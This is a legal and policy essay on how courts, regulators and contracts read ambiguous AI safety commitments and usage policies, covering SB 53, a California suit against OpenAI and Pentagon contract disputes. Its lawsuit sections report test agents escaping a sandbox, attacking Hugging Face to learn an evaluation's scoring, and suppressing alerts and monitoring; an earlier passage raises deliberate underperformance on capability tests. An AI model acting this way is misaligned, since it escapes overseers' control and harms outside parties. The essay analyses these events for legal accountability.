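Fair notice is the principle that the state may not punish people under a rule whose meaning they could not reasonably have known. The leading case applying it to agency rules is *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). General Electric was disposing of electrical transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulations required the company to rinse the transformers with solvent and then burn the solvent. General Electric distilled the used solvent first, then burned the separated PCBs and reused the rest. The EPA considered the extra step a violation and fined the company $25,000.

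The appeals court accepted the EPA's reading but threw out the fine. It asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the EPA's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's public statements. General Electric could not have, because the text was unclear and the EPA itself had struggled to settle on a meaning. A court can therefore accept an agency's reading of a rule without letting the agency punish past conduct.

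The Supreme Court protected reasonable mistakes in a different way in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007). A federal law requires insurers to tell customers when a credit report leads to an "increase" in their premium, and customers can claim $100 to $1,000 each for a wilful violation. Safeco did not notify new customers because it thought a first premium could not be an increase. The Court rejected that interpretation but found it reasonable given how little guidance existed, so Safeco had not acted recklessly. It added that bad faith would not have changed that conclusion.

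After *Safeco*, companies accused under other laws began to defend themselves with reasonable readings that their lawyers had thought of only after the conduct in question. The Supreme Court limited this defence in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Government health programmes paid pharmacies no more than their "usual and customary" price for a drug. Safeway, one of the pharmacy chains in the case, allegedly sold a popular cholesterol drug to nearly all its cash customers for $10 while reporting usual prices of $81 to $109. The chains argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that someone could reasonably have read it as the ordinary retail price.

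The Court unanimously ruled that liability under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claims. It gave the example of a driver who sees a sign requiring reasonable speeds. The sign is vague, but if a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 miles per hour is unreasonable, the driver cannot use that vagueness to excuse doing 80.

The pump operator would probably lose under *SuperValu* if its engineers had agreed in writing that "promptly" meant within a week. It might win under *Safeco*, where the only test is whether a reasonable operator could have read the word more loosely. *SuperValu* is the better model for self-written rules because a court can order a company to hand over the drafts, minutes and emails that show what it meant.

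Neither case decides how courts must treat safety frameworks, since each interprets one federal statute. *SuperValu* also leaves a company largely protected if it honestly believes a biased reading. Students in the bargaining experiments seem to have believed the readings that favoured them, and a safety committee that does the same is not lying.

### The reading against the drafter

When a court has to choose between reasonable meanings of a contract term, it generally prefers the one that works against the party that drafted it. This doctrine is called *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". In *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995), the brokerage Shearson had written a standard contract that sent disputes to arbitration and was governed by New York law. Arbitrators awarded two customers $400,000 in punitive damages. Shearson objected that New York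 law allowed only courts to make such awards. The Supreme Court found the contract ambiguous and upheld the award, partly because Shearson had drafted the contract.

The usual justification is that the drafter could have avoided the ambiguity most easily. OpenAI could easily have added four words about long-range autonomy to its misalignment rule, while nobody outside the company could change the text. This reasoning would favour the stricter reading.

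However, the doctrine has limits. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the Supreme Court described it as a last resort, to be used only after a court has failed to work out what the parties meant. It also requires a contract, and a framework on a company's website is usually not one. Customers have not negotiated it, and many have never read it. A developer could also respond to strict readings by promising less. Insurers are limited in how far they can do this because they have to offer enough cover to attract buyers, but few people choose an AI model because its developer wrote a demanding framework.

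### The audience's reading

In advertising law, the audience's reading counts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading claim is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, whether or not it meant to deceive.

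Kraft's advertisements told parents that each slice of its cheese contained five ounces of milk. Kraft did use that much milk to make each slice, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements led parents to believe they were getting all of the calcium, and an appeals court upheld the decision in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992). Zoom's claim of "end-to-end" encryption raised the same issue, since the phrase could fit Zoom's technical reading and still mislead the people who relied on it.

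This approach suits promises to the public, because the audience never agreed to the author's private meaning. But the audience for a frontier safety framework is hard to define. Ordinary chatbot users would not know what "long-range autonomy" is. Safety researchers would, but they disagreed about the rule's meaning or found it unclear. The FTC would also have to show that a technical entry in a table was material to somebody's decision. That is easier to show for a business customer that asks about a supplier's security than for someone paying $20 a month for help writing letters. A developer could also argue that phrases like "robust safeguards" are puffery, vague praise that courts do not treat as a factual claim.

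### Retesting at Barr Laboratories

In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a judge decided how far a company may interpret a limit it helped write. Barr, a generic drug maker, proposed specifications for its products, like other manufacturers. These included the permitted range for the amount of active ingredient in a tablet. Federal rules required Barr to reject batches that failed and to investigate unexplained failures, but did not specify how many times a company could repeat a failed test before the batch counted as failed.

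The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accused Barr of repeating tests until it got results that it liked. To see why this is a problem, suppose that a batch is bad but has a 30% chance of passing any single test. The chance that it passes at least once in five independent tests is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

A company that stops at the first pass would release most of its bad batches, even though it had never changed the specification.

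Judge Alfred Wolin did not fully adopt either side's reading. He held that one result outside the specification does not always mean a bad product, because a laboratory can make mistakes, but that Barr had to investigate each such result. If the investigation showed a laboratory error, Barr could discard the result and test again. If the fault lay in how workers had made the batch, further tests could not cancel the original result. If the cause was unknown, Barr could do some retesting, but a procedure fixed in advance had to set when it would end, and Barr could not keep testing until the batch passed.

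Wolin also refused to treat industry practice as decisive. He considered it along with expert testimony, but still required a common practice to be reasonable and consistent with the purpose of the federal rules. He granted the government part of the injunction it wanted. The FDA later advised manufacturers to put the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand.

His solution deals with the timing problem better than any general presumption for or against the author. Barr could exercise scientific judgement, but only before seeing which answer would save the batch. An AI developer that reruns a capability test because the first result was "contaminated" could follow the same procedure by showing what went wrong, setting the number of reruns in advance and reporting all the results. The comparison is imperfect because a capable model may deliberately underperform, so reassuring results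 in tests for dangerous capabilities are often the suspicious ones.

### Whether an author can claim fair notice

Unlike General Electric, which could not rewrite the EPA's regulation, a company that wrote its own rule knows what it meant and can usually fix an ambiguity whenever it likes. It would be odd for such a company to argue that its own words surprised it. If courts accepted that argument, vague drafting would protect companies from punishment, and those that drafted most carefully would face the greatest legal risk.

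A sudden fine for breaching one reasonable reading of an old sentence could be unfair even to the organisation that wrote it. The organisation may know what it meant without knowing how a court will read it, and the penalty comes from the state. OpenAI wrote its misalignment rule in April 2025, before California had any law requiring developers to obey their frameworks. Staff who draft a planning document also do not choose words as carefully as lawyers who draft a licence.

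That reply weakens with time, because an author that knows about a second reading can hardly claim it was unforeseeable. OpenAI left the ambiguity in place for ten months after a published commentary had pointed it out. The Wolf Creek operator was penalised for misreading its specifications even though it had less freedom to change them, since it needed the nuclear regulator's approval.

Courts also demand less notice when they interpret a broad statute directly. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the systems of the hotel company Wyndham three times and took payment details of more than 619,000 customers. When the FTC sued over Wyndham's weak security, the company objected that the agency had never told it what security it needed. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court ruled that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the law against unfair practices,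 not to know the agency's standard with ascertainable certainty. After two break-ins, the company could hardly claim it lacked fair notice.

The fairest way to read an ambiguous commitment depends on what the state wants from the court. If it wants an order about future conduct, the court can choose the best reading and resolve a tie against the company that wrote the text, because nobody is being punished. If it wants a penalty, the court should ask whether the company held its reading honestly and reasonably at the time, and whether it had a chance to clarify the text. If it alleges that the company misled people, what those people understood should count for more than what the company meant. No US court has yet adopted this approach for AI frameworks.

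### California's SB 53

SB 53 makes an AI developer's reading of its own framework a legal issue. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes the law as the first in a US state to regulate developers of frontier models. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

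A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from models it uses internally, among other subjects. The law does not specify how strict the thresholds or safeguards must be. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

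Another provision prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. It exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception therefore does not protect an honest but unreasonable claim, or a plausible one that the developer did not believe. It combines the objective test in *Safeco* with the subjective one in *SuperValu*.

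The exception covers only statements. The law lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation and includes no defence for a company that misread its own text in good faith. Suppose a company followed the lenient reading of an ambiguous clause, such as OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards, and announced that it was in compliance. If California sued, the outcome would depend on which reading the court adopted and what the company's staff had believed.

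| | Staff believed the lenient reading | Staff believed the strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Court adopts the strict reading** | Breach of the framework; the statement is protected if it was reasonable | Breach of the framework; the statement is also unlawful if material |
| **Court adopts the lenient reading** | No breach | No breach, although staff thought there was one |

In the top left cell, the company has broken the law through a reasonable mistake. It could argue that a penalty would violate fair notice, or ask for a small one, because SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation. SB 53 does not say whose reading the court should prefer, and it gives developers no way to ask the state for a binding interpretation in advance.

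Under the rule on material changes, a developer that presents a new reading as a clarification can say that it has changed nothing and owes no justification. If a court later decides that the reading was an amendment, the developer may also have missed the 30-day deadline. A cautious developer would therefore publish its reasons for any new reading, which takes little effort.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue to recover it. If delaying a model cost its developer $10 million a day, one maximum penalty would equal the cost of about two and a half hours' delay. The law does not specify whether each model, each day or each missed requirement is a separate violation, so the total could be much higher. But for most large developers, the bad publicity and the forced disclosure of documents probably matter more than the fine.

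Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so critics such as the Midas Project can complain but cannot sue under it. This prevents many lawsuits over vague wording, but leaves the meaning of most clauses untested unless the Attorney General's office has the staff and political will to act. According to Jenner & Block, the Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help with enforcement.

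Before the bill became law, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The legislature agreed to a much narrower provision, which lets a state office accept an equivalent federal standard for reports of serious incidents, but a developer must still follow its own framework.

### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

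California's first major lawsuit over frontier AI safety came from an accident during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. The agents escaped the supposedly isolated test environment through a software flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, according to a letter to Sam Altman from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

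The 15 attorneys general wrote that the agents wanted to steal an answer key. METR, which later investigated, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop such tests until it could show that they were under control, and wrote that it might have violated consumer-protection law.

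California opened a formal investigation in September. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena at the start of October in a press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

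#### What California's case rests on

The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices and lets a plaintiff base a claim on a breach of almost any other law. But in the opening allegations, California relies on OpenAI's public assurances and conduct, not on a particular clause of a framework.

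According to those allegations, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. California says these statements were misleading because OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That resembles an accusation under SB 53, but here California uses it as evidence that the company's assurances were untrue.

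By suing over OpenAI's assurances, California can avoid most of the argument about what the company's framework meant. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the public's understanding counts and the state need not prove that OpenAI intended to mislead. SB 53 would have been harder to use because it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, and a claim that a sandbox is secure may be about neither. The state would also have had to identify a duty in the framework that OpenAI had broken, which is difficult because the framework OpenAI published in May is so general.

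OpenAI can still argue about what its assurances meant. "Robust" monitoring need not be perfect, and saying that a company uses sandboxes does not guarantee that nothing will escape. The assurances would be harder to defend if, as California alleges, staff had already seen signs of escapes. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

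The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise. California argues that the danger from OpenAI's testing affects a large part of the public and outweighs the tests' social value. If a court agreed, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it had followed its framework perfectly.

The state wants court orders on how OpenAI develops and tests models, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But courts can count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation.

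#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That is a fair point about who should be regulated, but a weaker defence to a charge of misleading the public, since each company is responsible for what it said.

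The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. In the complaint, California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details. The state says this figure is higher than the number OpenAI had made public (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responded that it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state's counterexample is an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

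OpenAI had meanwhile made another promise that depends on interpretation. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", which commits it to a conservative reading. Disclosing fewer than the 80 known losses of control might break that commitment, but some of the 80 may have been trivial or still under review.

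No court has ruled on any of these allegations. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring. He also said that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could also reveal what OpenAI's staff thought their safety documents required. A settlement might keep that evidence private and leave the legal questions unanswered.

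#### Private plaintiffs

Four days before California sued, four nonprofit organisations brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer law as the state's case. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under that law, but they can ask a court to order a company to change its behaviour.

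Such cases could let private plaintiffs enforce SB 53 despite the Attorney General's exclusive power to do so. The nonprofits could argue that this power covers only penalties, so a private plaintiff may still seek an injunction by citing a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice. Developers would answer that the legislature deliberately left enforcement to one public official. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to deal with the practice it is suing over.

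### The federal inquiry and the standing of state law

The FTC is also investigating the industry. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

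The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it could judge safety promises by what reasonable customers understood. It could also follow the approach in *Wyndham* and treat weak safeguards as unfair regardless of what a company promised. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. The FTC has not announced any conclusion about whether a developer broke the law.

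Whether California can keep enforcing its AI law depends partly on the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed a plan to override state AI laws through a defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the provision out. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

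An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. An opponent of SB 53 could argue that it burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. California could argue that SB 53 differs because test results and security measures are less politically contentious than opinions about hate speech. But a developer's view of what counts as catastrophic risk is also partly an opinion.

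In its October announcement, the California Attorney General's Office said it had opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI and would keep defending California's laws. Its suit against OpenAI is less exposed to such attempts than a case under SB 53 would be, because it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to every business in the state. A federal measure aimed at AI-specific rules could remove the duty to follow a published framework without removing the duty not to mislead the public.

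## Usage policies: who decides what a restriction on customers means

Usage policies bind customers, not the developers that write them. The 12 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits anything to its Claude models, including people using another company's chatbot built on Claude. Anthropic writes the rules, monitors whether customers follow them, and can suspend those who do not.

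A developer usually gains from reading its own safety framework loosely, but with a usage policy it can gain from either a strict or a loose reading. It can read the policy strictly to drop a customer who attracts bad publicity, or loosely to keep one who pays well. It can therefore interpret the same unclear word differently for a small customer and a large one, and neither is likely to learn how the developer treated the other.

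The developer can also grant exceptions. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to develop weapons, run targeting software or track people without their consent. But Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with a government customer if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and the safeguards adequately address the potential harms. Under such a contract, a defence ministry might use Claude to write guidance software for armed drones, which the policy would forbid a start-up to do.

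Openly making an exception to a policy is more honest than reading the policy loosely, because nobody has to pretend that targeting software is something else. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's enforcement discretion has the same advantage. But the Commission earns nothing by granting discretion to a nuclear operator, whereas Anthropic sells its product to the governments it exempts.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

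Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Defense Department on special terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Amodei refused on 26 February.

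Both restrictions contain unclear words. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and attacking targets. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, but the contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", could cover some of them too. If a program selects 100 targets and an officer has one minute to approve the list, a human is in the loop but has less than a second per target. A strict reader could call that system fully autonomous.

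Amodei's main example of surveillance involved data that the government buys. Under current law, it can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A government lawyer might argue that analysing records the department lawfully bought is not surveillance. Amodei accepted that some mass surveillance may be legal because the law has not caught up with AI. A contract for "any lawful use" would therefore have permitted part of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

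Hegseth's wording would have ended the argument over "mass" and "autonomous", but "lawful" also needs interpreting. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected the phone records of millions of Americans under a statute that covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers read "relevant" to include nearly everyone's records, since some might later be useful, and a secret court agreed. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorise the programme. During those nine years, a supplier that had agreed to any lawful use would have had little basis for objecting.

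### What OpenAI agreed with the department

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract nevertheless lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The news site The Decoder criticised that phrase for leaving a lot of room for interpretation.

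In the weapons clause, the department agrees not to let the models independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not apply where none of these requires human control. The contract cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban fully autonomous weapons.

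OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models, which run only in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a weapon with a dependable connection.

The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it might have allowed monitoring under almost any constraint. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They specified that this ban covers tracking people through commercially acquired data, which was Amodei's example. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

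The added clause is stricter than Anthropic's restriction in one respect, because it omits the word "mass" and so appears to protect a single person. But the word "intentionally" excludes information about Americans that an agency picks up while watching foreigners. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as permitting any lawful surveillance. OpenAI could reply that this reading would leave the clause with no effect, and that courts avoid such readings.

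OpenAI also expects the contract to hold if the government loosens the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording supports this for the weapons directive, which the contract cites by its date of 25 January 2023. The wording is less convincing for "applicable law", which usually means the law in force when somebody acts.

### Who would decide a disputed use

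| | Anthropic's restrictions | The department's demand | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Is it mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare? | Is it lawful? | Is it lawful and outside the added limits? |
| **Who answers first** | Anthropic and the department, each for itself | The department's lawyers | The department's lawyers, with OpenAI's staff and filters as a check |
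| **What the company can do** | Object under the contract, or train the model to refuse | Very little if the department considers the use lawful | Block the use, or end the contract after a breach |

Suppose an analyst wants a model to search purchased location data to identify everyone who attended a protest. Anthropic would probably call this mass surveillance, and the department could answer that one protest is not "mass". The department's preferred wording would leave the decision to its own lawyers. The search looks prohibited under OpenAI's amended contract, and OpenAI could block it, but only if its filters or security-cleared engineers detected it.

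Courts would seldom hear such a dispute. The protesters would probably never learn of the search, and even people who suspect surveillance struggle to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. The company could sue over its contract if it knew about the use, but a supplier that wants further work has a reason to settle quietly.

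### Whether a private firm should decide

According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the department held that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors may not dictate operational uses. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict surveillance, but no one elected Amodei. A company could also reinterpret an unclear term after a change of management, perhaps during a war.

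Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, and argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that his two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". This distinction is hard to maintain, because somebody has to decide whether a particular operation falls within an excluded area. In February he had written that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government gave a court evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The two accounts may be compatible if the operation was only hypothetical, but the department had some reason to expect interference.

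Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company does not govern anyone by declining to sell something. The department had signed a contract containing the restrictions and could buy from a competitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the demand to allow all lawful use highly unusual, and noted that Anthropic was willing either to continue under the existing contract or to end it and help with the transition. This reply works while the government has other adequate suppliers, but it would be much weaker if only one company had a good enough model.

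Anthropic is also better qualified to judge autonomous weapons than surveillance. It argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons, which a model's developer is well placed to assess. Its objection to surveillance was that the law allows too much, a political opinion on which an AI company has no special expertise. A company may still refuse work for political reasons, but it cannot then ask the government to defer to its knowledge.

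OpenAI's agreement still left some decisions to the company's own judgement. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring around its models, so in practice it could stop a use that the department considered lawful. The department accepted this power while objecting to Anthropic's contractual restrictions.

### The supply-chain designation and the lawsuits

Besides changing suppliers, Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department either. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied this label to an American company. Hegseth relied on two statutes, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

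In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she considered the department free to choose its AI vendor but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government, without proper notice. She also pointed out that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he labelled the company a risk, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

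A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September in a case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the majority read as not requiring a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the supply-chain-risk label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

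Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". The department's reading of the contract was therefore enough to justify its fear, even if it was wrong. Steptoe notes that the majority also resolved ambiguity in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did require malicious intent.

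On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors. This should concern OpenAI too, because the department could describe it as a risk for the same reason if its filters blocked something the department thought it was entitled to do. OpenAI could, however, point to a contract that leaves the filters to its discretion.

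The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending in early December. The department could keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

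Neither court decided what "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare" means. The department could demand different wording, turn to OpenAI and penalise the supplier that refused, so it did not need to win the argument over what the terms meant. Ordinary customers, by contrast, have to accept the policy as written.

### The ban on cruelty towards models

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a rule, effective 12 November, against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and it regards measures like this as precautions that are easy to take. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of that day's changes as clarifications of existing rules. The rule on abusive behaviour is an amendment, because it prohibits conduct that the policy had not covered, though customers had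 five weeks' notice.

Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model but did not define either adjective. It said the ban is for extreme cases in which users repeatedly act cruelly with "no discernible purpose", not for ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes or research. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the company did not immediately reply when journalists asked what counts as abusive or cruel.

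These reassurances appear in the announcement but not in the rule. Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic wrote exceptions into the text, such as those for parody in the section on disinformation and for authorised testing in the section on hacking. A customer could reasonably ask why the rule has no similar exceptions for novelists and researchers. Anthropic could later read the rule more strictly without changing the policy's text.

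"Needless" is the hardest word to apply. Someone who insults Claude for an hour every evening to relieve stress has a purpose, though Anthropic might not accept it as one. A novelist who makes Claude play the victim in a long torture scene has a better purpose, but it may not be clear from the conversation alone.

Claude usually makes the first decision about whether a user is being abusive. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic still enforces the rule mainly by letting Claude end abusive conversations, which some models have been able to do since August 2025. When Anthropic introduced that feature, users could start a new conversation immediately. The best defence of the vague wording is that it does little harm if the usual penalty is an ended conversation, while a detailed list of forbidden insults would be easy to evade and might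 catch harmless jokes.

The defence does not cover account suspensions, which Anthropic's general enforcement powers also allow. Businesses have more to lose than individuals. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that a company with a public chatbot built on Claude may be at risk because of how its users behave. If a shop's customers bullied its chatbot, the shop might have to answer for conduct it neither wanted nor saw.

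### Dual-use work in cybersecurity

Dual-use work can serve either attack or defence. A request to find the weaknesses in a piece of software could come from its maker, who wants to fix them, or from a thief. Anthropic's rule depends mainly on consent. Customers may not look for or exploit vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, but they may test systems they own or operate, or work within an authorised programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. The wording is fairly clear, but the rule is hard to apply because Claude cannot easily check whether a customer who claims to have permission is telling the truth.

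OpenAI's rules on dual-use cyber work also prohibit unauthorised testing, but the company acknowledges that experts may disagree on edge cases. One such case might be a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed. Defenders use these attacks to check whether their own computers have the fix, and criminals use them against people who have not installed it. Competent specialists who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether a model should write one for a stranger.

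The admission is honest, but it makes punishing customers harder to justify. If experts may disagree about a request, a customer who followed one expert's view has not clearly done anything wrong. It would be fair to refuse the request, but not to ban the customer over a single borderline case.

Both companies have measures short of a ban. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it routed some risky-looking requests to a less capable model and let customers who verified their identity apply for fuller access. Anthropic states that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, and security professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. These schemes reduce mistaken refusals, but the developer chooses who qualifies. They also help the developer judge who the customer is more than whether a particular task is permissible.

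### What a customer can do about a mistake

Anthropic's appeal process is much the same whether it suspends someone for cruelty or for hacking. Under its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user logs in and fills out a form, and the Safeguards team reviews the case. Someone who has only received a warning can send an email. The Safeguards team also designs the monitoring that detects violations, so it reviews the results of its own system. Under OpenAI's terms of use, customers who think it suspended them in error can appeal to its support team. Neither company has an outside appeals body like the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's content decisions.

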